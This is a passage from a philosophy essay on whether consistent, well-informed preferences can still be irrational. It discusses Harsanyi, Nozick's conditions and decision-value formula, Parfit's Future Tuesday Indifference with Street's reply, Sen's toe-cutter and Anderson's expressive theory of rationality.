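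A defender could count a preference as rational only if it would survive every accurate way of presenting the facts. Jack's wish to quit might well pass this test, since both the death rates and the photograph of the lung support it. The professor might find that he has no rational preference between the two jobs. Such gaps are consistent, and many decision theorists already allow for them, but he went through the procedure because he couldn't decide, and this result wouldn't help him do so.

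David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) discuss choices between whole ways of life. To compare two lives properly, it seems a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one can spoil her judgment of the other. Sobel uses the example of an Amish life. For many Amish people, part of the experience is never having lived any other way, and someone with vivid memories of a dozen other lives can't share that. We could imagine wiping her memory before each life and restoring everything at the end, but she would then have to weigh many incompatible outlooks at once, and it isn't clear why we should trust her verdict. Rosati adds that absorbing all this might give a person a very different character, so her original self could reasonably ask why the changed person's preferences should count for her.

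Harsanyi's discussion of caviar suggests a partial reply. The philosopher James Griffin had described a man who doesn't like caviar but would love it if he trained his palate, and argued that an informed-preference theory would wrongly credit him with enjoying it now. Harsanyi answers that the man's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate, not an untrained one. Similarly, we can ask what the well-travelled woman would want for herself with the character she had before she set out. This answers much of Rosati's worry about whose preferences count, but not Sobel's worry, because the traveller may no longer be able to appreciate what she would be choosing for her earlier self.

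These objections are most serious for anyone who wants a complete ranking of possible lives. They matter much less when Jack has the wrong neighbour, or when Harsanyi's patient with pneumonia asks for a drug that won't work against it. In such cases learning one missing fact is enough to change the preference, so we don't need to imagine anybody knowing everything.

### An informed eccentric

Rawls imagined a man who spends his time counting blades of grass. His beliefs about grass may be accurate and his preferences consistent. He may have tried music and friendship and still prefer counting grass. Harsanyi doesn't accept this as an informed preference, because he requires preferences to be genuine as well as informed. He calls a preference spurious if it comes from self-deception or an inner compulsion, as when a neurotic washes his hands dozens of times a day. He thinks the grass-counter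 "certainly comes under this heading", on the grounds that the more pointless a person's behaviour seems, the more likely it is to result from psychological disturbance.

That may be good evidence about most people who count grass, but we could find out that this man has no compulsion. Perhaps he takes Sundays off, stops when his sister visits, and has never felt that he must go on. Harsanyi could then reject the preference only because counting grass is pointless, which is a judgment about the end itself.

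If the man still wants to count grass after picturing the alternatives, and says so, Brandt and Gauthier have no further objection. All three philosophers can criticize more than a theorist who asks only for consistency, since a man can be consistent in pursuing the wrong neighbour, but they can't criticize Jack if he is calm and well informed and still wants to kill the right neighbour's roses. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, give starker examples: a preference for eating mud and one for exterminating a racial minority. They say that anyone who thinks rationality consists in satisfying one's preferences would have to accept these too if they survived information and reflection. Defenders of that view reply that we should stop calling the mud-eater irrational if he really knows what he wants, and they ask what stronger standard their critics could offer that wouldn't be arbitrary.

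## Can a consistent and informed preference still be irrational?

Calling the mud-eater irrational requires a standard that is stricter than consistency and information, and that doesn't just express the speaker's own tastes. The philosopher Robert Nozick looked for one in the fifth chapter of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where he proposed 23 conditions on rational preferences, but hardly any of them concern what a preference is for. Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen addressed the content of preferences more directly, by describing people who seem irrational because of what they want.

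### Nozick's default theory

In a passage that the philosopher Eric Pacuit quotes in his lecture notes, *Rationality*, Nozick concedes that instrumental rationality lies within the intersection of all theories of rationality, and that perhaps nothing else does. Philosophers of every view agree that someone who wants to catch the 8:15, and knows that it leaves from platform 4, shouldn't wait on platform 2. Nozick calls the instrumental theory the default because, unlike other theories, it doesn't seem to need a justification for its claim to describe rationality. *What's Special about Humeanism* cites him when it suggests that Humeanism, the view that a person's reasons depend ultimately on attitudes such as desires, may be the default position.

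The question for Nozick is whether instrumental rationality is "the whole of rationality", and agreement about platforms doesn't settle that. Philosophers can accept that we should take suitable means without accepting that rationality requires nothing more, so that further claim needs a defence. They may also disagree about why means matter. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, denies that desires provide reasons at all. If I want to relieve your headache, he would say that my reason to fetch an aspirin is that your headache is worth relieving, and that I would have this reason even without the desire. He and the Humean usually agree about what to do only because most of what people want is worth achieving.

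Nozick gives two reasons for thinking that the default, instrumental theory of rationality is incomplete. First, he thinks actions can have "symbolic utility", which Ian Hacking's 1994 review in the London Review of Books explains as what they mean to us beyond their direct consequences. Second, he thinks a theory of rationality should cover goals, and that it matters to us not to be creatures who merely serve whatever desires they happen to have. This concern explains why we might hope the instrumental theory is incomplete, but it doesn't show that it is. Nozick admits that no adequate theory of the rationality of goals exists and that nobody has yet answered Hume's remark about the scratched finger. He offers his conditions as a start.

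### How far do the 23 conditions get?

Some of the conditions concern the structure of ordinary, first-order preferences. Nozick begins with axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and then asks for reasons. If a person prefers x to y, at least one of these must be true:

- She would switch to preferring y for a small gain.
- She has some reason to prefer x to y.
- She has some reason to want to have this preference.

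A woman who reaches for the blue mug rather than the green one for no reason meets Nozick's condition if she would switch to the green one for a penny. A tennis player who has no reason to prefer one pair of socks to another also meets it if she has a good reason to keep the preference, such as that it calms her. The axioms of decision theory would also allow someone to give up a million dollars rather than drink from the green mug, as long as her other preferences were consistent with this one. Nozick wouldn't allow this unless she had a reason.

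Nozick also rules out desires that a person knows she can't fulfil, and goals that she knows she has no feasible way to reach, however long the route. Clara, who couldn't get into medical school, can still rank medicine above pharmacy after she has stopped making plans to be a doctor, because Nozick treats preferences, desires and goals separately. His conditions therefore don't conflict with Elster's view that it was a sign of autonomy if she still thought medicine would have been better. Nozick also wants some goals to be stable, since a person who changed all her goals every week would finish very little.

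Second-order preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. Nozick says that a person lacks "rational integration" if she desires something and also desires not to desire it, as Jack does with cigarettes. Losing either desire would satisfy this condition. Jack should probably lose the craving, but a man whose parents taught him to be ashamed of wanting to marry another man might do better to lose the shame. Some philosophers doubt that inner conflict is always a defect. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that ambivalence, by which they mean unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. A daughter at the end of her father's long illness may want him to live and also want it to be over, and it isn't obvious that wanting only one of these would make her more rational.

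The list comes closest to requiring particular ends in the conditions about what a person needs in order to have and pursue preferences, such as being alive and able to act on her choices. Nozick thinks a rational person will want these things, other things being equal, and that preferring to be dead for no reason is irrational. A patient in unbearable pain has a reason, and so does a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. A thin theorist can accept most of this, because staying alive is a means to nearly everything else a person might want. The exception would be someone who wanted only to be dead. He would lose nothing he wanted by dying, so Nozick could call him irrational only by objecting to the content of his preference.

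Finally, Nozick says that a person's preferences should be in equilibrium with her beliefs about their causes, which means that they should survive her learning where they came from. They should also come from a reliable process. If a man always adopts the tastes of the last person he spoke to, his preferences might be consistent today, but they won't stay consistent as he talks to people with different tastes.

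Nozick models this on his theory of belief, in which a rational belief has reasons behind it and comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The comparison is less helpful for preferences, because truth is a standard that doesn't depend on the believer, while a reliable process for forming preferences is just one that tends to produce preferences meeting the other conditions. If those conditions don't exclude an end, requiring reliability won't exclude it either.

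The man who wants to ruin his rival can meet all of these conditions. He can cite an insult as his reason, be glad to have the ambition, look after his own health and liberty, and come from a family that has always taken revenge this way. Nozick's list excludes much that the axioms allow, such as the million-dollar mug, almost entirely without requiring any particular end. But it excludes most of this by requiring reasons, and it doesn't specify what counts as a reason.

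### Agony on a Tuesday

An example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) challenges the view that a consistent and informed preference cannot be irrational. A hedonist cares about how pleasant or painful his future will be, and cares equally about every part of it except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but beforehand he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no superstition or theory about Tuesdays. Parfit says that "this indifference is a bare fact" (quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*).

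On a Monday, the man's preferences about the coming week can satisfy all the axioms. Suppose a plan's utility starts at 0 and falls by 1 for each unit of pain on any day except Tuesday. An operation on Tuesday with 9 units of pain has a utility of 0, and an operation on Wednesday with 1 unit has a utility of −1, so he books Tuesday. He would also choose 1 unit for certain on Wednesday over an even chance of 4 units or none on Thursday, because the gamble has an expected utility of −2. He maximizes expected utility just as the hospital planner does.

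He can still lose money, though. If the clinic first offers him Wednesday, he will pay $50 on Monday to move the operation to Tuesday. Just after midnight he will start to care about Tuesday's pain, and will pay another $50 to move it back. This doesn't violate the axioms, because they apply to his preferences at one time, and his preferences changed between Monday and Tuesday. He can also avoid the second payment by making a booking on Monday that he can't cancel, but he would then have the agony on Tuesday.

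He won't switch for a small gain, because a great deal of pain is at stake, so he has to meet Nozick's demand for a reason. If "because it will be Tuesday" counts as a reason, he meets it easily. If it doesn't, he may still have a reason to want the indifference, since it gives him one day a week that he never dreads. If he doesn't care about that either, Nozick could call him irrational, but only by assuming that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony, which is a judgment about what is worth preferring. Even a rule requiring indifference between days would breach neutrality in the way Broome described.

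### From Tuesdays to substantive rationality

We can set out the argument against neutrality like this:

1. The man's preferences are consistent, and he knows that agony will feel just as bad on Tuesday as on any other day.
2. It is irrational of him to prefer agony on Tuesday to a mild pain on Wednesday.
3. So a consistent and informed preference can be irrational.
4. The best explanation is that he fails to respond to a reason. What agony is like counts against it, whatever day it is.
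5. So rationality is partly substantive, meaning that it depends on what a person prefers as well as on how the preferences fit together.

The fourth step draws on Parfit's general theory. He thinks the most important practical reasons are reasons for having desires, and theories that derive all reasons from desires can't recognize them. But he also distinguishes what we have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what is rational, which depends on our beliefs. A hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is on fire may act rationally when she jumps into the canal outside, although she has no reason to. So if the man believes that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter, his preference could be rational even though his belief is false. Parfit seems to exclude this by stipulating that the indifference is a bare fact. The man has no such belief, and he is indifferent even though he knows what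 the agony will be like.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if the man became fully rational, he would recognize that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad his pains are, and would start to care equally about pain on every day. A Humean will reply that if "bad" describes how the pain feels, the man already knows this. If "bad" means that he has a reason to avoid the pain, the Humean denies that he has such a reason until he cares about avoiding it.

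It also isn't clear whether the trouble with Parfit's man is that he draws an arbitrary line or that he doesn't care about agony. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at a cliff's edge without a rope. When someone warns him that he could spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, he says he couldn't care less. *The Politics of the Self* goes further and describes imaginary creatures whose lives consist of brief parts, each indifferent to the others. Neither the hiker nor these creatures single out Tuesdays. If we find the hiker only reckless, then the arbitrary line is what bothers us about Parfit's man, and a rule against arbitrary distinctions might be enough to criticize him. If we find the hiker just as irrational as Parfit's man, we seem to think that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.

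### Could later desires supply the reason?

The philosopher David Sobel has tried to reach Parfit's verdict while still deriving all reasons from what people care about. As Shemmer explains, Sobel proposes a transfer principle, under which someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, which will give him a reason to stop it. Sobel can therefore conclude, without assuming that agony is bad in itself, that the man already has a reason on Monday to choose the other operation.

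Sobel justifies the principle on the grounds that a person who follows it serves her own concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes what is in dispute, that concerns a person will have later should count for her now. My birthday in ten years will be my birthday, but I have no reason to celebrate it today. The principle also seems to require too much. If I knew that in middle age I would lose all my intellectual interests and care only about money, I would have to start working now for a life that doesn't attract me. Shemmer thinks future reasons sometimes have authority now, partly because people often misjudge what they currently care about. The young hiker may care about his legs more than he realizes. But Parfit stipulates that the man in his example really doesn't care, so that man may not be irrational on Shemmer's view.

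### Street's reply

Sharon Street denies the second step of the argument. In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", she argues that if we describe such an agent fully and coherently, he looks very strange but not mistaken. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two ways she fills in the details of the case.

In one version, which follows Parfit's description, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot. It is almost as though a different agent took over his body once a week. We may well object to what he does on Monday, but perhaps for the same reason we object to hurting someone else.

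In the other version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls him Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history makes him detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals. If he were in pain in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he no longer minded the pain. It seems perfectly sensible for Indy to book his operations for Tuesdays.

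Chappell replies that Indy's case is too easy, because his pains on Tuesdays may not be as bad as his pains on other days. He tests Indy with a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that also convinces Indy it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks we will see that he only appeared reasonable.

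This shows that Street can't defend Parfit's man just by pointing to Indy's calm. The objection is less effective against an agent who chooses the machine on Tuesday and stands by his choice. Chappell says this agent seems just as irrational, and many readers will agree, but Street argues that such reactions may come from imagining someone with ordinary human concerns and one inexplicable gap. Sobel's principle doesn't settle the matter either. He defines agony as a state that a person wants to avoid, so Indy isn't in agony on an ordinary Tuesday, but in the machine he wants the pain to stop. Whether that later desire gives him a reason beforehand to avoid the pain depends on the transfer principle.

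### Sen's knife

In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen describes a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. When someone asks whether he has considered what having no toes will be like, he says he hasn't and doesn't intend to, because cutting them off is what he wants. He adds that, as he understands it, he is rational as long as he pursues his goal intelligently. On the thin conception, the most useful advice we can give him is about his means, such as using a sharper knife.

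Sen's example is partly about the man's refusal to think, which Brandt or Harsanyi could also criticize. To test whether a preference's content alone can make it irrational, we have to suppose that he has thought about shoes, balance and pain, and still wants to cut off his toes for no further reason. Most people would still call him irrational. A defender of neutrality can say that they are using the word loosely to mean only that what he wants is bad or that they can't understand him.

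People who call such a preference irrational don't seem to mean that it is bad, since few people would call the man who ruins his rival irrational, and he wants something worse. They don't seem to mean that it is bad for the person who has it either. Freud put up with more pain than he needed to in his last illness, but we don't call his choice irrational once we know that he wanted to think clearly. Some people want a limb amputated because it has never felt like part of their body. Their loss would be as great as the toe-cutter's, but many of us hesitate to call them irrational once we know their reason.

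Reading "irrational" as "unintelligible" fits these cases better, because the verdict weakens once we see what the person sees in the act. But a thin theorist who dismisses the verdict because it rests on unintelligibility may undermine her own verdict that circular preferences are irrational. Pacuit's notes quote Gerald Gaus, who defends the axioms on the grounds that we can't understand people who blatantly ignore transitivity as acting sensibly. If being unintelligible makes someone with circular preferences irrational, the thin theorist needs to explain why it doesn't make the toe-cutter irrational too.

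She could answer that the two cases puzzle us in different ways. The planner with circular preferences has no best site, so we can't tell what would count as helping her. We know exactly what would help the toe-cutter, but we can't see why he wants it. This difference is real, and it gives her a principled reason to call the planner irrational but not the toe-cutter. But someone who already thinks people can fail to respond to reasons for wanting things will say that both are failures of rationality.

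### What would decide between the readings?

More examples probably won't settle the dispute, since Parfit and Street can agree about everything the Tuesday man does and feels. They disagree about whether the nature of agony gives him a reason to avoid it regardless of what he cares about. If it does, he fails to respond to an obvious reason, which is like failing to draw an obvious conclusion from one's evidence. If it doesn't, he has made no mistake, even if we find him hard to understand.

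Whether a preference is intelligible depends partly on who is judging it. In a town where everybody was indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, people would find each other easy to understand. If "irrational" meant only "unintelligible to us", calling them irrational would describe only how much they differ from us. Parfit has to say that they are all making the same mistake. He can't prove this to them from premises they already accept, because he thinks that the idea of a reason can't be explained in other terms, and they may not agree that agony on a future Tuesday counts against anything.

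If agents who began with very different concerns came to care about pain on future Tuesdays just by understanding more clearly what agony is like, that would be some evidence for Parfit. If this happened only to agents who already cared about their future in general, that would be some evidence for Street. We can't learn much from how people change their minds on reflection, because nearly all of us start out caring about our own future pain, on Tuesdays as on any other day.

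## Does rational action express values or maximize them?

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends an expressive theory of rationality. She argues that we value people and things in many different ways, and that an action is rational if it adequately expresses rational ways of valuing them. She thinks a theory of rationality should begin with the people and things a person cares about, and get to outcomes later.

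### Loving, respecting and using

A woman may love her son, respect a colleague, admire a pianist and use a kettle. These attitudes differ in kind, not only in strength. Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), describe an attitude toward a person as a set of dispositions to notice, feel, deliberate and act in certain ways. Loving parents notice whether their toddler has eaten, and are alarmed when she pokes a key into an electrical outlet. Their alarm makes them see the danger as an urgent reason to act. A kettle's owner notices when it leaks, and can replace it with a better one without disloyalty.

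Each way of valuing has its own standards. Piper's *Making Sense of Value* (1996), a critical discussion of the book, gives the example of parents who are proud of their children's achievements but feel only indifference or regret when the children are in danger. We wouldn't say these parents value their children at all.

An attitude can also have the wrong object. Anderson and Pildes say that practical reason doesn't require us to befriend anyone in particular, but that it is irrational to befriend an evil person. A thin theorist can't agree, because someone can consistently want an evil friend while knowing exactly what that friend is like.

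In Anderson's view, something is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it. In a passage Piper quotes, Anderson says it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things involved in them. For example, it makes sense to value a son's recovery because it makes sense to care about him. Someone who starts with a list of good outcomes may end up caring about the son only as a place where one of them can happen.

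Anderson's example of an ugly bracelet shows how an object's value can depend on a person. A woman cherishes the bracelet because a friend gave it to her. If they became enemies, it would make sense for her to stop cherishing it, even though the bracelet would look the same.

### Staying away from the hospital

Anderson and Pildes adapt an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard to show how the theory assesses actions. They compare three plans:

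- I will avoid visiting my mother in the hospital so that I don't give her my contagious illness.
- I will avoid visiting my mother in the hospital to spare myself unpleasantness.
- I will avoid watching television to spare myself unpleasantness.

The second plan is arguably wrong and the other two are fine. Anderson and Pildes locate the fault in the connection between the act and its goal, because it is callous to treat one's own discomfort as a sufficient reason for not visiting one's mother. Neither the act nor the goal can be the fault by itself, since the first plan also includes staying away from the hospital and the third also aims to avoid unpleasantness.

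Someone who maximizes value would add up the good and bad effects of each option. Suppose a visit would give the mother 5 units of happiness and the daughter 8 units of unpleasantness. If the daughter counts both equally, visiting scores −3 and staying home scores 0, so she stays home. If she counts her mother's happiness double, visiting scores 2 and she goes. On the expressive theory, she shouldn't treat her mother's company as something that enough unpleasantness, such as a bad smell in the corridor, could outweigh.

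The two approaches also differ when they recommend the same action. Suppose the daughter is contagious, knows it, and stays home only because hospitals are unpleasant. She does what is best for her mother, so there is nothing to criticize if only results matter. Anderson and Pildes would say she is right to stay home but does so for a callous reason.

Expressive theorists don't tell people to ignore consequences. We express love and respect largely by trying to do people good, and a daughter who never thought about how her visits affected her mother would hardly be loving. But these theorists also don't tell people to produce as much expression as possible, and a benevolent person aims to help others rather than to be benevolent. The theorists compare expressive norms to the rules of grammar, which limit how we speak without making it our goal to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible.

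A thin theorist can accept much of this as a description of callousness and still ask what it has to do with rationality. Anderson and Pildes often write "rational or morally right attitudes", and the fault in the second plan could be purely moral. The answer seems to depend on whether the daughter loves her mother. If she does, her reason for staying away doesn't fit what she cares about, and a thin theorist could criticize that as a kind of incoherence. If she doesn't, Anderson has to say that she ought to have some other attitude, such as respect or gratitude, and that she is irrational, or at least wrong, to lack it. Only this second criticism conflicts with neutrality about ends.

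### Can one scale measure everything we value?

Anderson thinks that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. Her argument against a single scale is roughly that love, respect and use make different considerations count as reasons, and that some of them rule out certain exchanges. A scale records only how much value something has, so one that included both a friend and a kettle would leave out what we need to know to decide how to treat each of them. In another passage that Piper quotes, Anderson concludes that there is no sense in maximizing the value of goods that have no common measure. She also thinks that we often have no use for an overall comparison. We can work out what we owe a friend and what we owe a parent without deciding which relationship is worth more.

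This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that everything valuable contains some amount of a common ingredient, such as pleasure. It is less effective against utility theory, because a utility function represents how someone ranks options, not how much of an ingredient they contain. A woman who loves her son and merely uses her kettle can have a utility function as long as she can rank the options that involve them. To show that she has none, Anderson would need cases in which she can't rank her options.

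The small-improvement argument provides such cases. Suppose a cellist has two job offers. An orchestra in another city would pay her $60,000 a year, and a school near her mother's house would pay $52,000. She has thought about it for weeks and doesn't prefer either. Then the school offers $52,500. She prefers the school job at the higher salary to the same job at the lower one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra job.

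If she had been indifferent at first, both jobs would have had the same utility, say 10. If an extra $500 adds 0.1, the school job would now have a utility of 10.1, and she would prefer it. Since she doesn't, she wasn't indifferent. She didn't prefer either job, so her ranking had a gap, which violates the completeness axiom.

One reply is that the cellist has a ranking but hasn't discovered it. This is more plausible for the value of the jobs than for her preferences. One job could be better for her without her knowing it, but if she has thought carefully and still leans neither way, it is hard to see what a hidden preference would consist in. Other philosophers say that it is vague which job is better or, like Ruth Chang, that the two can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. None of these replies restores a single precise number for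 each job.

Despite the gap, she can still maximize in a looser sense. We can represent her with two utility functions. The first gives the orchestra 12 and the school 10, while the second gives the orchestra 8 and the school 10. She prefers an option only if it scores higher on both. Raising the school's score to 10.1 still leaves her without a preference, but if the school offers $64,000, its score rises to 12.4, which is higher than the orchestra's on both. As long as neither job scores higher on both, she can take either. Anderson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She says that when two options make adequate but very different sense of what a person values, "reason permits the pursuit of either one".

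The small-improvement argument also doesn't establish Anderson's claim about different ways of valuing. Someone might be unable to rank two paintings that she admires in exactly the same way, but easily rank her son's life above her kettle.

### Nozick keeps a formula

Nozick agrees with Anderson that actions can matter for what they express, but he thinks we can still calculate what to do. An action has what he calls symbolic utility when it stands for something and takes on some of that thing's value. Anderson and Pildes note that Nozick came to regard his earlier libertarian theory as inadequate because it overlooked how much it matters to people to express their social ties jointly and officially.

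In *The Nature of Rationality*, he proposes that a rational agent chooses the action A with the highest decision-value:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is causal expected utility, which weights each outcome by how likely the action is to cause it. EEU is evidential expected utility, which weights each outcome by how likely it is given that the person performs the action, even if the action is only a sign of it. SU is symbolic utility, and the three Ws are weights.

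Suppose Jack, the smoker who wants to quit, is offered a cigarette at a party that would give him 2 units of pleasure. Going on smoking for life has a utility of −100, and quitting has a utility of 0. The cigarette itself would raise the probability that he goes on smoking for life only from 50% to 51%. But accepting it would suggest that his resolve was already weak. Of people in his position, 70% of those who accept go on smoking for life, compared with 40% of those who refuse. Accepting also symbolizes being someone who always gives in, and we can assign that symbolic meaning a utility of −5.

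His causal expected utility is 2 − 0.51 × 100 = −49 if he accepts, and −0.50 × 100 = −50 if he refuses. His evidential expected utility is 2 − 0.70 × 100 = −68 if he accepts, and −0.40 × 100 = −40 if he refuses. With weights of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, the result is:

| | Causal | Evidential | Symbolic | Decision-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −49 | −68 | −5 | −43.35 |
| Refuse | −50 | −40 | 0 | −42 |

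He should refuse. If only causal expected utility counted, he should accept. He should also accept if the weights were 0.9, 0 and 0.1, since accepting would then total −44.6 and refusing −45.

Nozick arrived at the weights by thinking about Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 whatever she did, but people who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer. Nozick noticed that people's choices change with the amount in the open box, which suggests that they give some force to both causal and evidential reasoning. He takes the weights to measure how much force each way of reasoning deserves. But he has no method for setting them, and two people who agreed about everything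 else could use different weights and choose differently.

In a passage that Anderson and Pildes quote, Nozick mentions both "the symbolic meanings our culture attributes to things" and "the ones we ourselves bestow". Jack may have bestowed a meaning on tonight's cigarette by adopting the principle that he will never smoke again. Nozick (1991) says in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* that principles group actions, so that we view or treat the actions in a group alike. Jack's principle therefore lets tonight's cigarette stand for all the others, which it might not do otherwise.

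Nozick's formula does not restrict what an action may stand for, so it is as neutral about ends as expected utility theory is. Bankrupting a competitor gains decision-value if it stands for a family's honour, just as keeping an ugly bracelet does if it stands for loyalty to a friend. Other considerations can also outweigh an action's symbolic value. If the cigarette gave Jack 5 units of pleasure, accepting would score −40.8 and he should smoke it.

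### Writing expression into the utility function

A maximizer may object that what an action symbolizes doesn't need a separate term. If the hospital patient's daughter minds being callous, we can describe one of her outcomes as "staying home callously" and give it a utility of −4. Visiting still has a higher utility, −3, so she visits. *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (Hausman, 2005) supports this kind of reply, since what an action expresses could be one of the factors that determine a person's overall preference.

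The reply works well for some cases that seem to count against maximizing. Steele (1996), writing on Nozick's view of sunk costs, sets out the economist's doctrine that only avoidable costs, which always lie in the future, should affect a decision. Anderson thinks that a person must consider her past actions to work out what she can sensibly do now. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, shows how someone could accept both views. He argues that, as social creatures, we may reasonably care about the story others can tell about us, and so want to continue a project because of what we have already put into it. A man who finishes a bad novel so that his four years of work won't look like a waste is acting for a future result, but he wants that result only because he has already spent the four years.

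But this reply requires the outcome to include the daughter's reason for acting, since staying home to protect her mother isn't callous. That makes the outcome an odd prize for a lottery, because if a coin toss determined whether she stayed home, she wouldn't be staying home callously. Wedgwood's worry about redescribed outcomes therefore applies here too, and we may lose the proof that she has a utility function.

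Moreover, she can put −4 on staying home callously only if she has already judged that staying home for this reason would be callous, and how bad that would be. The utility function therefore only records the judgment that Anderson's theory is meant to explain.

The most important drawback arises with a daughter who doesn't mind being callous. The extra term is 0 for her, so staying home is still her best option. A maximizing theory can represent anyone who follows Anderson's norms, but it doesn't imply that someone who ignores them is making a mistake, which defenders of neutrality don't consider a drawback.

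One common complaint about the reply seems unfair. Anderson's supporters might say that it has the daughter visit in order to express love, when she should visit for her mother's sake. But if utility only represents her preferences, she doesn't think about the −4 at the bedside.

Anderson's theory has its own difficulty. Suppose the mother is in the hospital where the daughter's child died, and the daughter can't face going in. Most of us wouldn't call her callous. Anderson can say that concern for oneself is also a rational attitude, and that unbearable grief is a different sort of reason from a dislike of hospitals. This is plausible, but many cases fall between the two, and without a scale she has to decide them by judgment. A maximizer can give every case a number, but the number is only as good as the judgment behind it.

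### Whose preferences?

In *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, a later essay that discusses Sen's idea of commitment, Anderson (2001) complains that economists use the same concept of preference to explain what people do, define how well off they are, and determine what it is rational for them to choose. She argues that the third use depends on who is choosing, a question that utility theory doesn't address. In her view, maximizing the satisfaction of one's own preferences is a valid principle only for people who regard themselves as isolated individuals, and people who regard themselves as members of a group should act on a principle that the members could adopt together.

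Anderson and Pildes draw on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to explain what makes a group of this kind. In their example, several neighbours dig out the same street after a snowstorm. They may all have the same goal, know about each other's efforts and even coordinate them, but they aren't yet digging together, because any of them could go indoors without owing the others an explanation. They become a "we" when each openly commits to the job on condition that the others do.

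This applies to the two charities that were each tempted to advertise. If their directors ask what they should do together, they compare the totals for good causes: $1 million if neither advertises, $900,000 if one does and $800,000 if both do. They then conclude that neither should advertise.

*Unstrapping* may be less of a break with maximizing than its title suggests. *Don't Explain*, a comment that discusses it, points out that when people cooperate in this way, each may act against her individual preferences, but "we" choose exactly what is in our interest, so the group is still maximizing. Anderson does add that an agent has to identify with some group, or with none, before there is anything to maximize, and that consistency doesn't determine which. Her argument doesn't rule out bad groups either, since two gang members can dig a tunnel under a bank together in the same sense that the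 neighbours clear the street together.

### What if the shared standards are bad?

Anderson holds that even private attitudes depend on other people. She says that one can honour someone only in a society with recognized ways of showing honour, and that the same is true of other distinctive ways of valuing things. In their joint article, she and Pildes add that the standard for expressing an attitude adequately is public. Teenagers who blare a car horn at midnight may only mean to call a friend, but they express a lack of consideration for the neighbours.

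Piper objects that this leaves out people who can't express what they feel. She describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her what looks like a ring box. The woman is shocked to find a ceramic pin with a clown's face inside. He may have meant that he loves the clown in her, or that he is a clown offering himself. His gift fails by public standards, but he may still value her. Piper also asks how anyone could invent a new way of expressing an attitude if having the attitude required conforming to existing norms.

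Anderson says that if a society lacks the norms its members need to express valuations they endorse on reflection, it is rational to invent some. Piper replies that this concedes that valuing something doesn't always require shared norms, since people must then be able to have the valuations before the norms exist. Piper seems right about that. Anderson could give up the claim that valuing always requires shared norms and keep the more modest claim that they help us express and understand what we value.

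The more serious problem concerns justification. Anderson thinks our attitudes make sense if others would endorse them after a discussion in which nobody competent is excluded, everyone has equal authority to criticize, and all apply their reasons consistently. Piper imagines a man who has lived in three cultures and been an outcast in each. He has come to value solitude and facing his own mortality. He knows all three cultures better than their members do, but he trusts none of them and doubts they could ever see his point. Piper thinks his values can be rational even if others would never endorse them after such a discussion. It is enough that he can explain them by his experiences, cite them as reasons for what he does, and hold them coherently.

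This protects the outcast, but also others, such as a man who wants to ruin his rival. He can trace the wish to an insult, give the wish as his reason for hiring away the rival's employees, and hold it without incoherence. Piper accepts that values can be rational without being morally acceptable to anyone. Her standard is therefore not much stricter than the thin one, and someone who wants to criticize the vindictive man's end will prefer Anderson's.

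A 1995 review of Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* in the journal *Hypatia* argues that her social account of rationality can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. A racist society may have clear norms for expressing contempt, and most of its members may endorse them.

Anderson can reply that a norm for expressing contempt doesn't make the contempt rational. The discussion she requires must also include the people held in contempt, with the same authority to criticize as everyone else, and they would be unlikely to endorse it. But a racist may deny that the people he despises are competent to take part, or that their criticisms carry equal weight. Anderson then has to defend equal authority as a requirement of reason, and she can't do that by appealing to a discussion that already assumes it.

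The Hypatia reviewer thinks this failure also helps the theory account for the complexity of racism. Public meaning may help here, because people can express attitudes they don't know they have. In an example from Anderson and Pildes, a book reviewer interprets a novel in ways that make its author look simple-minded. She isn't aware of any contempt for him and might sincerely deny it, but she finds it hard to imagine him as sophisticated.

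## Is neutrality about ends a method or a thesis about reason?

Anderson wants to show that a racist's contempt is irrational, which a defender of neutrality thinks nobody can show. Many economists who call themselves neutral about ends have never taken a side in that dispute. They may mean any of five things:

- Division of labour: economists trace the consequences of people's wants, and leave it to psychologists to explain how the wants form.
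- Modelling choice: models that take preferences as given predict behaviour well enough for the purpose.
- Deference: economists who give advice shouldn't overrule what people choose for themselves.
- Scepticism: nobody can know which judgments about value are true.
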